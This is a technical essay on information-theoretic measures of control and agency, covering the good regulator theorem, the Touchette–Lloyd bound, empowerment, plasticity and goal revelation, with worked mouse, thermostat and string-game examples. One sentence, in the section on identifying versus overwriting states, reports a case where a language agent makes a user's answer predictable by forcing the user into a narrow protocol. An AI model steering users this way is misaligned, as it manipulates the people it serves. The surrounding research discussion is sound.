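In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem in a paper whose title became a slogan, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their set-up, the regulator responds to the system's state, and the outcome depends on the state and the response. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

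The proof shows that the best regulator never responds to the same state of the system in ways that lead to different outcomes. If it did, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever of those outcomes is already more common overall. The best regulator might still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this is needlessly complex. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

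This is a much weaker claim than the title suggests. A switch stuck in one position also makes one definite response to every state, so it counts as a model of whatever room it is in. If leaving the heater off gives the least variable temperature, a switch stuck in the off position is even a good regulator. The theorem does not show that a regulator contains a representation of the system, predicts what the system will do or learns anything about it. It also does not cover suboptimal regulators, and it assumes that the regulator can observe the state.

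John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, proposed a repair in 2021. In his version, the regulator must summarise its observations before it is given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary has to preserve all the information in the observations about the system's state. Such a summary is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, but the result depends on the variety of tasks, which Conant and Ashby did not assume.

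### Counting optimisation in bits

A room's temperature can have low entropy and still be wrong, as when the room is reliably too hot. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that takes preferences into account. It ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the negative logarithm of that fraction. If a field has 1,024 squares with cheese in one of them, a mouse that reaches the cheese has achieved log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits of optimisation. A mouse that only reaches the best quarter of the squares has achieved 2 bits.

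Yudkowsky's measure shows how hard a target was to hit, but only after someone has chosen the target by ranking the outcomes. If we rank squares by how close they are to a particular rock, the rock scores 10 bits by lying where it is. The measure also needs a baseline. Counting all squares equally means comparing the mouse with something that is equally likely to end up on any square.

These bits are also not interchangeable with bits of information. Suppose a burglar has time to try one code on a safe with 2²⁰ possible codes, about a million. A guard tells him the code 1% of the time, and otherwise he guesses. The mutual information between the code and his attempts is only about 0.12 bits, because it is an average over all occasions. Yet he is about 10,000 times as likely to succeed as he would be without the guard, a gain of 13.4 bits on a logarithmic scale. If the guard instead always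 answers one yes-or-no question about the code, the burglar can get a full bit of information, but his chance of success at most doubles.

Wentworth found an identity that separates the part of success that depends on the goal from the part that does not. Given a utility function u, define a goal distribution q that makes better outcomes more probable:

q(y) = 2^u(y) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. If p is the distribution of outcomes that a system actually brings about, then

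E[u(Y)] = log₂ Z − [H(Y) + D(p‖q)]

Since Z does not depend on what the system does, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the entropy of the outcome plus its KL divergence from the goal distribution q. This sum is the average length of a description of the outcome in a code built for q. For the mouse choosing between two sides, we can give cheese a utility of 2 and no cheese a utility of 0, so q gives cheese a probability of 0.8.

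| Trials in which the mouse finds cheese | Entropy | KL divergence from goal | Sum | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.322 | 1.322 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.322 | 2.322 | 0 |

A mouse that always finds the cheese and one that never does have equally predictable outcomes, and only the KL divergence from the goal distribution distinguishes them. The divergence alone is a poor guide, though, because it is lowest for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. A system that tried only to match the goal distribution would therefore fail on purpose some of the time.

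The identity holds for every utility function, so it is not evidence that a system has one. The split between the two terms is also partly arbitrary. Doubling the utilities does not change the mouse's preferences, but it changes q and therefore how much of the mouse's shortfall counts as divergence. The entropy stays the same, so it is the natural place to look for a theorem that applies to any goal.

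### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved such a theorem in 2000. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a controller that can see the state of its environment with one that cannot. In the terms used here, the theorem is

ΔH ≤ MaxBlind + I(X;A)

- X is the state of the environment before the action, and Y is its state afterwards.
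- A is the action. The policy p(a|x) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the dynamics p(y|x,a) give the probability of each result.
- ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the amount of entropy that the policy removes.
- I(X;A) is the information that the action shares with the starting state. It is zero for a blind policy and positive for a sighted one.
- MaxBlind is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove under the same dynamics, starting from any distribution of states at all.

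Engineers call blind policies open-loop control and sighted policies closed-loop control. The original proof treats the system, controller and surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays the same. A more elementary proof uses Touchette and Lloyd's observation, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that a sighted controller behaves like a collection of blind ones, each with its own starting distribution.

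1. Sort all the occasions by the action taken. On the occasions when the action was a, the starting states have some distribution p(x|a).
2. A blind policy that always takes action a, starting from p(x|a), would produce exactly the same results. By the definition of MaxBlind, H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ MaxBlind.
3. This holds for every action, so it holds on average: H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ MaxBlind.
4. Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y|A) ≤ H(Y), and therefore H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ MaxBlind.
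5. Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, which the controller can leave alone or swap. Swapping the states without looking never makes the system's state more predictable, so MaxBlind is zero. A controller that looks first can always bring the system to the same state, and it removes as many bits of uncertainty as it gathered by looking. More generally, MaxBlind is zero whenever each action moves different states to different states, and the theorem then reduces to Ashby's law.

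The mouse with two sides to choose from is another such case. Here X is the side with the cheese, and Y is whether the mouse eats. A mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722 bits. This reduction of 0.278 bits equals the mutual information we calculated for the mouse at the start.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If the uncertainty grows by at least λ bits per step whatever a blind controller does, a sighted controller must take in at least λ bits per step to stop the growth, and more than that to reduce the uncertainty.

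### Guessing a string

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, illustrates it with a game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, and the player enters a string of their own. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing should enter any string except 00000. If the player enters 11111, the output is 00000 in two of the 32 cases, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings in one case. Its entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits, only slightly less than the original 5. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, which matches the computer's string twice as often.

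| Digits seen | Entropy of output (bits) | Entropy removed | Information guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

To fill in the last column, we need MaxBlind. From an even distribution over all strings, the best blind player removes only 0.06 bits. But if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always enters 11111 always gets 00000, which removes 1 bit. No blind player can do better from any starting distribution, because a fixed entry merges only two strings into one, which removes at most 1 bit. Entering strings at random doesn't help, since Touchette and Lloyd showed that some single fixed action is always at least as good as a random mixture. So MaxBlind is 1 bit, and anyone who sees a perfect player remove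 all 5 bits can conclude that the player's entries carry at least 4 bits about the computer's strings.

The true minimum is about 4.8 bits. It is slightly below 5 because when the computer picks 00000, the output is 00000 whatever the player enters. The guarantee is much looser for weaker players. The player who sees three digits removes less than 1 bit, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish this player from one playing blind.

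One further bit of information can remove more than one further bit of entropy. In the table, the fifth digit removes a further 2.83 bits, because the first four are of little use without it. The theorem limits the total entropy that a player can remove, and a player with five digits is still within the limit of 6 bits.

An observer can raise the theorem's guarantee from 1.17 bits of information to 3 by having the computer pick only strings that end in 1. The player who sees four digits then always matches them and removes all 4 bits of entropy. The observer could also keep the original game and sort the outputs by the player's entry, which replaces H(Y) with H(Y|A) and raises the guarantee to 3.06 bits. But someone who can see the entries and the computer's strings could calculate the mutual information directly, so the theorem is most useful to someone who sees only the environment before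 and after the player acts.

*Proof Explained* also describes a harsher version of the game, in which a wrong entry makes the computer output one of the other 31 strings at random. A blind player can at best break even, so MaxBlind is zero. With strings that end in 1, the guarantee for the player who sees four digits rises to 4 bits, exactly the amount of information those digits carry.

This version shows why MaxBlind has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability. A blind player is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.48. A sighted player needs only 1 bit of information to match the string every time and remove the 1 bit of entropy. If we used the blind player's result for this starting distribution, −2.48, as MaxBlind, the inequality would wrongly imply that the sighted player could not remove any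 entropy. The mistake is easy to make because comparing the two players from the same starting distribution seems fairer.

### What entropy reduction proves

If a ball is equally likely to start at any of 1,024 places in a bowl and always ends at the bottom, the entropy of its position falls by 10 bits. This is twice what the perfect player achieved in the string game, but it proves nothing about information or purpose. The bowl sends every starting position to the same place whatever anyone does, so MaxBlind is also 10 bits and the minimum information the theorem guarantees is zero bits. Nor has the entropy vanished from the world, because friction turns the ball's energy into heat that spreads through the bowl and the air. The physicist Inés Samengo argues that whether one finds a fall in entropy depends on which variables one tracks.

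What the theorem implies for the thermostat depends on how the room behaves. If the room is so well insulated that it always settles at the same temperature, MaxBlind is as large as it was for the ball, and the thermostat's information is not needed to explain the result. In the room with 16 temperatures, where the heater only shifts them, a blind heater removes no uncertainty about the temperature, so holding the room at one temperature takes at least 4 bits of information. An on/off switch supplies at most 1 bit per decision, so the thermostat has to make at least four decisions.

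The theorem covers a single action, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated actions as a separate problem. But if the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the present action, we can apply the theorem at every step and add up the results, as in the thermostat example. The same calculation works for the bacterium *E. coli*. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast, describes how the bacterium finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

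Suppose such a bacterium starts anywhere in a dish of 1,024 equal regions and ends up anywhere in the 16 regions nearest the sugar, so the entropy of its position falls by 6 bits. If blind swimming can only scatter bacteria, the bacterium's decisions to swim or tumble must have carried at least 6 bits in total about where it was and which way it was heading. This minimum depends on the assumption about blind swimming. If the water near the sugar were so thick that bacteria got stuck in it, they would gather there without sensing anything.

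So the theorem distinguishes the bacterium from the ball, provided we know what blind action could achieve. Like mutual information, it doesn't distinguish success from failure, and it guarantees a full bit of information even for the mouse that always flees the cheese. Touchette and Lloyd consider the ability to limit a system's entropy necessary for controlling it, but not sufficient.

Information does not guarantee a reduction in entropy either. In the original string game, a player who sees all five digits could enter the opposite of each one. Their entry would carry 5 bits about the computer's string but never match it, so the output would keep its full 5 bits of entropy. A player who saw none of the digits would do slightly better. If actions have no effect on the environment, more information cannot help a policy reduce entropy.

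### Less than a model of the world

In the interview, Wentworth says that biologists talk about *E. coli* as an agent that gathers information, keeps an internal model and makes decisions, but they model it as a system with simple dynamics and some feedback. He wants a way to work out the bacterium's goals and its model of the world from those dynamics. To do this, he looks for what he calls selection theorems, which show that any system selected for success at something must have a certain property. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is one of these if we read it as showing that sufficient success requires information.

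But the information it guarantees is only a correlation between the action and the present state. A model of the world would also include how the world responds to actions. *Proof Explained* lists this as an open problem, since a policy can carry plenty of information about the state and still choose actions that do not suit the dynamics. A player who copies the digits in the string game may not know why copying works.

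*General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The more accurately the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. The theorem covers only agents that can achieve a range of goals, so it gives no reason to attribute a model to a thermostat, which does one thing well.

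Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked what follows from success at a single goal that extends over many steps. Their environment has n states, and in each one the agent can take any of m actions. The observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The agent can see which state it is in, and its policy assigns one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues proved that learning which policy is optimal for a given reward gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, its discounted reward or its long-run average reward.

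The proof uses a symmetry among the mⁿ possible policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of the actions wherever a second policy chooses differently gives an environment in which the second policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set.

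Suppose a bacterium is heading either towards food or away from it, and can either swim on or tumble. Two possible actions in each of two states give four policies, so the optimal one carries 2 bits. If the optimal policy is to swim on when heading towards food and tumble when heading away, an observer can infer that swimming on is the better way to keep a good heading and tumbling is the better way to change a bad one. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not address these facts about how the world works. A rock has only one "action" in every state, so its policy carries log₂ 1, or zero, bits.

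An environment with three states and two actions takes 12 numbers to describe, and the optimal policy gives only 3 bits of information about them. To get those bits, an observer must also know that the policy is optimal, and for which reward. Since the theorem holds for every reward that varies between states, it also holds for the reverse of any such reward, so the worst policy carries as many bits as the best. Harwood and colleagues add that they make no claim about what form a model takes inside the agent. The theorem is therefore compatible with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots do better without explicit models because they can consult the world itself.

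### Steering towards a goal

Entropy ignores the goal, and an obvious remedy is to use a measure that includes it. In August 2026 a researcher posted a theorem of this kind on an online forum and disclosed making significant use of two AI models to work out the proofs. The theorem therefore deserves more caution than Touchette and Lloyd's, which appeared in a physics journal and has a proof that anyone can check in a few lines.

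The theorem replaces entropy with a loss. In each situation, the policy produces some distribution of outcomes, and the loss is the KL divergence between the goal distribution and this one, averaged over situations. The baseline is the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve in the same situations. The theorem then has the form

baseline loss − policy's loss ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The correction is zero if the policy achieves the goal distribution exactly. Otherwise it weakens the guarantee, and the researcher argues that some term like it is unavoidable.

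When the correction vanishes, a short argument bounds the loss without the longer proofs. As with the compressed policy, I(X;A) is the average KL divergence between what the policy does in each situation and what it does overall. Compare the policy with a blind one that takes the same actions equally often but ignores the situation. Sending both through the same dynamics cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between their outcomes is at most I(X;A). The original policy's outcomes match the goal, so the blind policy's loss is at most I(X;A), and the best blind policy's loss is no larger.

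In one of the post's examples, it rains on half of all days, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it does not. Staying at home counts as failure. Without information about the weather, the person succeeds at most half the time, and the baseline loss is 1 bit. Someone who always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

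The older theorem guarantees nothing here. A person who always stays at home always fails, which is a perfectly predictable outcome, so MaxBlind is already 1 bit. The same would happen with the mouse if we allowed it to sit still and go hungry. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that the successful mouse used 1 bit, even though that mouse never sits still.

For a person who succeeds on 99% of days, the correction weakens the new theorem's guarantee. Rate–distortion theory gives the exact minimum in this case, about 0.92 bits. The new theorem is more useful for problems that are too complicated to solve exactly but whose baseline is still easy to calculate.

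In another example, a service can fail in six ways, and an operator has five repairs, some of which fix more than one fault. The operator always picks a repair that works. The new baseline depends only on how common the faults are and which repairs fix them, and a known iterative method from statistics can approximate it. The older theorem gives a weaker guarantee because MaxBlind covers every starting distribution, including those limited to faults that a single repair fixes. If one repair fixed four of the six faults, always using it would remove 2 bits from an even distribution over those four, without any diagnosis.

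The goal distribution need not favour a single outcome. A poker player who always raises with a certain hand is easy to exploit, so the best strategy mixes raising, calling and folding. In such cases an agent can succeed without reducing entropy, so entropy is the wrong quantity for a theorem about success.

This analysis requires someone to specify the goal. If the goal is to eat, the mouse that always flees the cheese has an infinite loss, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has any information. If the goal is to avoid cheese, the same mouse performs perfectly and must have at least 1 bit of information. An observer can try both goals, but a goal chosen to fit the actions is no better evidence than a utility function chosen the same way.

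### Identifying a state and overwriting it

A system can also make an outcome certain by acting so that the starting state doesn't matter. Someone who wants to be sure that a door is locked can try the handle to find out, or just lock it. Locking it makes the door's state certain without revealing whether it was locked before.

*Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft by Csaky (2026), formalizes this difference in theorems about agents that see only part of their world. An agent can predict a later state perfectly either by identifying the hidden facts that state depends on or by overwriting them so that its own actions determine the result. Identifying the facts requires enough memory to hold them, while overwriting them requires enough control to set the state. Csaky constructs cases in which an agent predicts perfectly while retaining no information about the original state. In one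 example, a language agent makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without working out what the user wanted.

Suppose the player in the string game has an extra key that makes the computer output 00000 whatever string it picked. Just pressing this key reduces the output's entropy to zero, so MaxBlind is 5 bits. A player who ignores the key, reads all five digits and enters them correctly uses as much information as before, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a player uses any. To find out which method a player uses, an observer would have to disable the key or hide the digits and see whether the player still succeeds.

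## How much a system can influence its surroundings

The theorems about steering start from a result that a system has brought about. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a system could bring about, whatever it actually does. A mouse in an open field has more empowerment than a mouse in a corner because it can reach more places, even if neither moves.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a channel whose input is what an agent does and whose output is what the agent later senses. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

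E = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; S)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are n actions in a row, and S is the sensor reading that follows them. If nothing is random, E is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

### Counting squares

Suppose a mouse on a large grid senses which square it is on. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Moving into a wall has no effect.

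| Position | Squares within one step | Empowerment (bits) | Squares within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but in the open they lead to only 13 squares, because going north and then east ends in the same place as going east and then north.

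Empowerment depends on the sensor as well as on the world. If the mouse sensed only which column it was in, one step in the open could lead to three different readings, so its empowerment would be 1.58 bits. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. With a perfectly precise sensor of a continuous quantity, empowerment could be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds noise to the sensor to keep empowerment finite, and the amount of noise then affects its value.

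Empowerment also depends on whether we take the state of the surroundings as given. Suppose the mouse that chooses between left and right senses only whether it is eating. If the cheese is on the left, the mouse's move determines whether it eats, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If we instead average over both positions of the cheese before calculating the capacity, the mouse eats half the time whichever way it goes, so its empowerment is zero.

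### Keeping options open

An agent can use empowerment as its only motivation by always moving to where its empowerment is higher. On a five-by-five board, an agent that looks two steps ahead would leave a corner and settle on the central square, the only one where no wall restricts its next two moves.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes agents in a simulated world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. The agents had no task, and chose actions according to an estimate of the empowerment they would have afterwards. They rearranged the blocks in ways that suited their abilities, so agents with different bodies left different structures. An observer might well have thought they were building for a purpose.

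This behaviour looks useful because being able to reach more places helps with many tasks, though not all. If the only cheese on the five-by-five board is in a corner, an agent that looks two steps ahead will stay in the middle and starve. A defender of empowerment could reply that an agent that looked far enough ahead would eat, because a dead agent has no empowerment. That is a good reason to expect empowerment to protect an agent's survival, but the behaviour then depends on how far ahead the designer lets the agent look.

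Empowerment is also a poor sign that a system is pursuing anything, because it doesn't depend on what the system does. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the choice of actions that achieves the channel's capacity is used only to calculate it, and generally differs from how the agent behaves. The mouse with two sides to choose from has an empowerment of 1 bit over its position whether it always reaches the cheese, always flees it or wanders at random. A thermostat with reversed wiring has the same empowerment as a working one, since both have a heater that could warm the room.

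### The flow in the other direction

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of how much an agent's surroundings influence the agent. It uses directed information, which resembles transfer entropy but takes account of the whole past and sums the results over all steps. An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions, maximised over a chosen set of environments, so a machine that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

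Mathematically, an agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, so the two can swap roles. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When two people play poker, for example, one player's influence over the other's play is the other player's plasticity.

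They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. The theorem applies to a particular agent in a particular environment, so empowerment here means the influence that the agent actually exerts. The sum of plasticity and empowerment equals the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. Over 100 steps with two possible actions and two possible observations, the sum is therefore at most 100 bits.

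Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random. In the last room, the lever fully controls the light. In a simplified version with 11 rooms, the lever in the middle room sets the light half the time and a coin toss sets it otherwise, so the light matches the lever 75% of the time. The mouse can exert up to 0.189 bits of influence per step there. When it exerts that much, it can learn at most 0.811 bits from the light beyond what it already knew from the lever's position.

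The tension holds only over the same period, so an agent can learn now and exert influence later. The theorem also limits only the sum of the two flows, so it forces a trade-off only on agents close to that limit. An agent well below the limit can increase both flows at once.

Under this definition, an agent in a deterministic environment always has zero plasticity, because its observations could not have been different given its actions. A mouse that reads signs in an unchanging maze would, oddly, count as unaffected by them. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, which could avoid this problem for agents that cannot remember everything.

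### Influence without purpose

The example of the mouse choosing between two sides shows how influence differs from purpose. The cue may affect the mouse's move, which then determines its position. The influence the mouse actually exerts is the information its move gives about its position when the cue is already known.

| Moves that match the cue | From cue to move (bits) | From move to position, given the cue (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
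|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.722 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mouse that always reaches the cheese has no influence by this measure, even though it moves itself there. Its move adds no information because anyone who has seen the cue already knows where it will go. The mouse that wanders at random has the most influence possible.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, extend this to agents with several possible goals. They treat the goal as a random variable G and define goal revelation as the mutual information between G and the path the agent takes. It measures how much an observer of the path learns about the goal. They prove that

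information from actions to path = goal revelation + information from actions to path, given the goal

The last term is zero if the agent pursues each goal deterministically, because its goal and what has happened so far then determine every action, so the actions carry no further information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model carried out their derivations, but anyone can check this step directly.

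Suppose a mouse in the open wants to reach one of four squares, each two steps away in a different compass direction. All four are equally likely, and it goes straight to the one it wants. Its path carries 2 bits of information about its goal, and the goal fully determines the path. The empowerment measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use counts whole paths instead of endpoints, so the 25 possible two-step sequences give log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. Maximising influence in this sense requires randomness, which pursuing a goal usually removes. To use all 4.64 bits, the mouse would have to choose uniformly at random among the 25 sequences, and it would then reach the square it wants only once in 25 attempts on average.

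This matters to people who want machines to assist people by maximising those people's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give the person either controls that reach every goal or a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. On the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, so the person's empowerment is 3 log₂ 8, or 9 bits. The useful controls give 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board.

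Maximising goal revelation would not be safe either. In another example, a person has two possible goals and reaches the chosen one 90% of the time. If the controls are swapped so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits but the person never succeeds. For the same reason, mutual information also failed to distinguish the mouse that flees cheese from the one that finds it.

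These cases are extreme by design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. They grouped the situations in sets of 50. In 57.8% of the sets, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation, compared with 2% expected by chance. Empowerment is therefore a useful rough guide to goal revelation when everything an agent can influence matters to it.

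Many goals can lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two distinguishable patterns of behaviour, watching the agent can reveal at most 1 bit about which goal it has. For example, a thermostat behaves the same whether its goal is to keep the room at a set temperature or only its sensor, unless something such as a nearby lamp makes the sensor warmer than the room.

### Information about one's own goal

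An agent that can have different goals has to keep track of which one it has. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, asked how much of this information it needs. If S is the agent's situation, A its action and U the reward it can expect, they look for the policy that minimises

I(G;A|S) − βE[U]

This is the same trade-off as in the compressed policy, applied to the agent's information about its goal instead of about the world. The term I(G;A|S) measures how much information about its goal the agent uses to choose an action when it knows its situation.

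For example, suppose a thermostat's dial is equally likely to be set to 18 or 22 degrees. If the room is below 18 degrees, the heater should be on at either setting, and if the room is above 22, it should be off. The setting matters only when the room is between those temperatures, so the thermostat needs 1 bit of goal information only then.

Van Dijk and colleagues simulated an agent in a building with six rooms, where any square inside a room could be the goal. The agent could get close to 90% of the best possible performance with about half the goal information that the best policy used. It needed the most goal information where routes to different doorways divided, and less in remote parts of the building, where most goals lay in the same direction. The amount of new goal information peaked at doorways and corners, where the agent stopped needing to know which room to go to and started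 needing to know where in the room to go. They propose this change as a general definition of reaching a sub-goal.

An agent that uses little goal information takes the same action for as many goals as possible. Like maximising empowerment, this keeps its options open, but only for goals it might actually have. It also hides the agent's intentions, because the goal information in an action is what an observer who knows the situation could learn about the goal from that action. In *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013), limiting goal information also leads to ritualised behaviour.

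An observer cannot use goal information to determine whether a system has a goal, because someone has to list the possible goals before calculating it. If there is only one possible goal, G has no entropy and goal information is zero. It is therefore zero for both a mouse that only ever wants cheese and a ball in a bowl. Van Dijk and colleagues also say that successful goal-directed behaviour need not involve an explicit representation of the goal.

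### Choice, effect and asymmetry

Other researchers have tried to define agency without mentioning goals. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as the capacity to act on predictions and gives three conditions for it. In these conditions, S is the state available to the agent when it acts, A is its action and S′ is the state that follows.

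- Choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the state does not fully determine the action.
- Effect: I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action helps to predict what happens next, even for someone who knows the state.
- Predictive asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′) is not zero, so predicting the outcome from the state and action leaves more or less uncertainty than working backwards from the outcome.

They also define bipredictability, the share of the total uncertainty that the two sides of the interaction have in common:

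P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

P cannot exceed one half, except in quantum systems. A simulated double pendulum, which is chaotic but takes no actions, had a P of about 0.48 and a ΔH of about zero. Trained versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, had a P of 0.33 (standard deviation 0.02) and a ΔH of −0.56 (standard deviation 0.22). Hafez and colleagues interpret the difference as a mark of agency.

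However, some of this difference follows from the definitions. Writing out both conditional entropies and cancelling the term they share gives

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A)

When a robot runs steadily, its state is about as uncertain at one step as at the next, so H(S′) = H(S) and ΔH = −H(A|S). The third condition is then just the first with a minus sign. For a pendulum with no actions and steady statistics, ΔH must be close to zero whatever the physics. Bipredictability (P) has a similar problem. In steady conditions, any uncertainty about the action increases the denominator without raising the numerator's maximum, so P falls below one half even if the actions are pure noise.

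*The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), a companion paper, uses these quantities to detect faults. The researchers disturbed 21 trained robots in eight ways, such as adding noise to the sensors or increasing gravity. An alarm based on P, ΔH and the two conditional entropies in ΔH caught 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for an alarm based on the robot's reward. Some of the advantage came from having four chances to raise the alarm, but P alone caught 73.2%. They tested only one kind of robot and did not check for false alarms on separate data. The results are better evidence that P detects changes in how a robot interacts with its surroundings than that it detects agency.

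### A switch driven by radioactive decay

Consider a lamp wired to a Geiger counter beside a weakly radioactive source. The counter has a 50% chance of clicking each second, and a click flips the lamp between on and off. Let S be the state of the lamp, A whether a click flips it, and S′ the state that follows.

Knowing the lamp's state doesn't help predict whether the switch will flip it, so H(A|S) is 1 bit and the switch has choice. Flipping the lamp changes its next state, so I(A;S′|S) is also 1 bit and the switch has effect. The old state and the switch's action together determine the new state, but the new state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which combination produced it, so ΔH is −1. The mutual information in P is 1 bit, and so is each of the three entropies in the denominator.

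| System | ΔH (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Trained HalfCheetah robots | −0.56 | 0.33 |
| Decay switch | −1 | 0.33 |

The switch meets all three conditions and has the same bipredictability as the robots. But it has no goal, since it does not tend to bring about any outcome, and it does not act on predictions. The mouse that always reaches the cheese fails the test because the cue fully determines its move, leaving it no choice. A thermostat without random faults also fails. Hafez and colleagues count language models as agents partly because they pick their words at random from a range of likely ones, so a model set to always pick the most likely word would no longer count as one.

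Whether the mouse has a choice depends on what S includes, and one could use this to defend the choice condition. If the mouse sometimes wants cheese and sometimes water, an observer who sees only the cue cannot predict its move, so the mouse has a choice again. But that choice exists only because the observer doesn't know what the mouse wants, and it disappears once the observer finds out.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. This criterion rules out the decay switch, because nothing about the lamp affects when the counter clicks. But if empowerment means the influence a system actually exerts, the criterion also rules out every agent that responds deterministically, including the successful mouse. If it means potential influence, the thermostat qualifies, and so does the thermostat with reversed wiring. The decay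 switch would qualify too if heat from the lamp made the counter slightly less sensitive.

Whether the decay switch has choice also depends on where we draw its boundary. If we count the radioactive source and the counter as part of the switch, the flips come from inside it and can't be predicted from anything outside it. If we count the source and counter as part of its surroundings, the switch detects each click and always responds in the same way.

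## Where the system ends and how far it determines itself

Whether the decay switch made a choice depended on whether we counted the radioactive source as part of it. Nearly every measure so far requires someone to set this kind of boundary before the calculation starts. Moving the boundary can change whether a system seems to pursue a goal, so several researchers have looked for a way to infer it from the data.

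### Where the lost information goes

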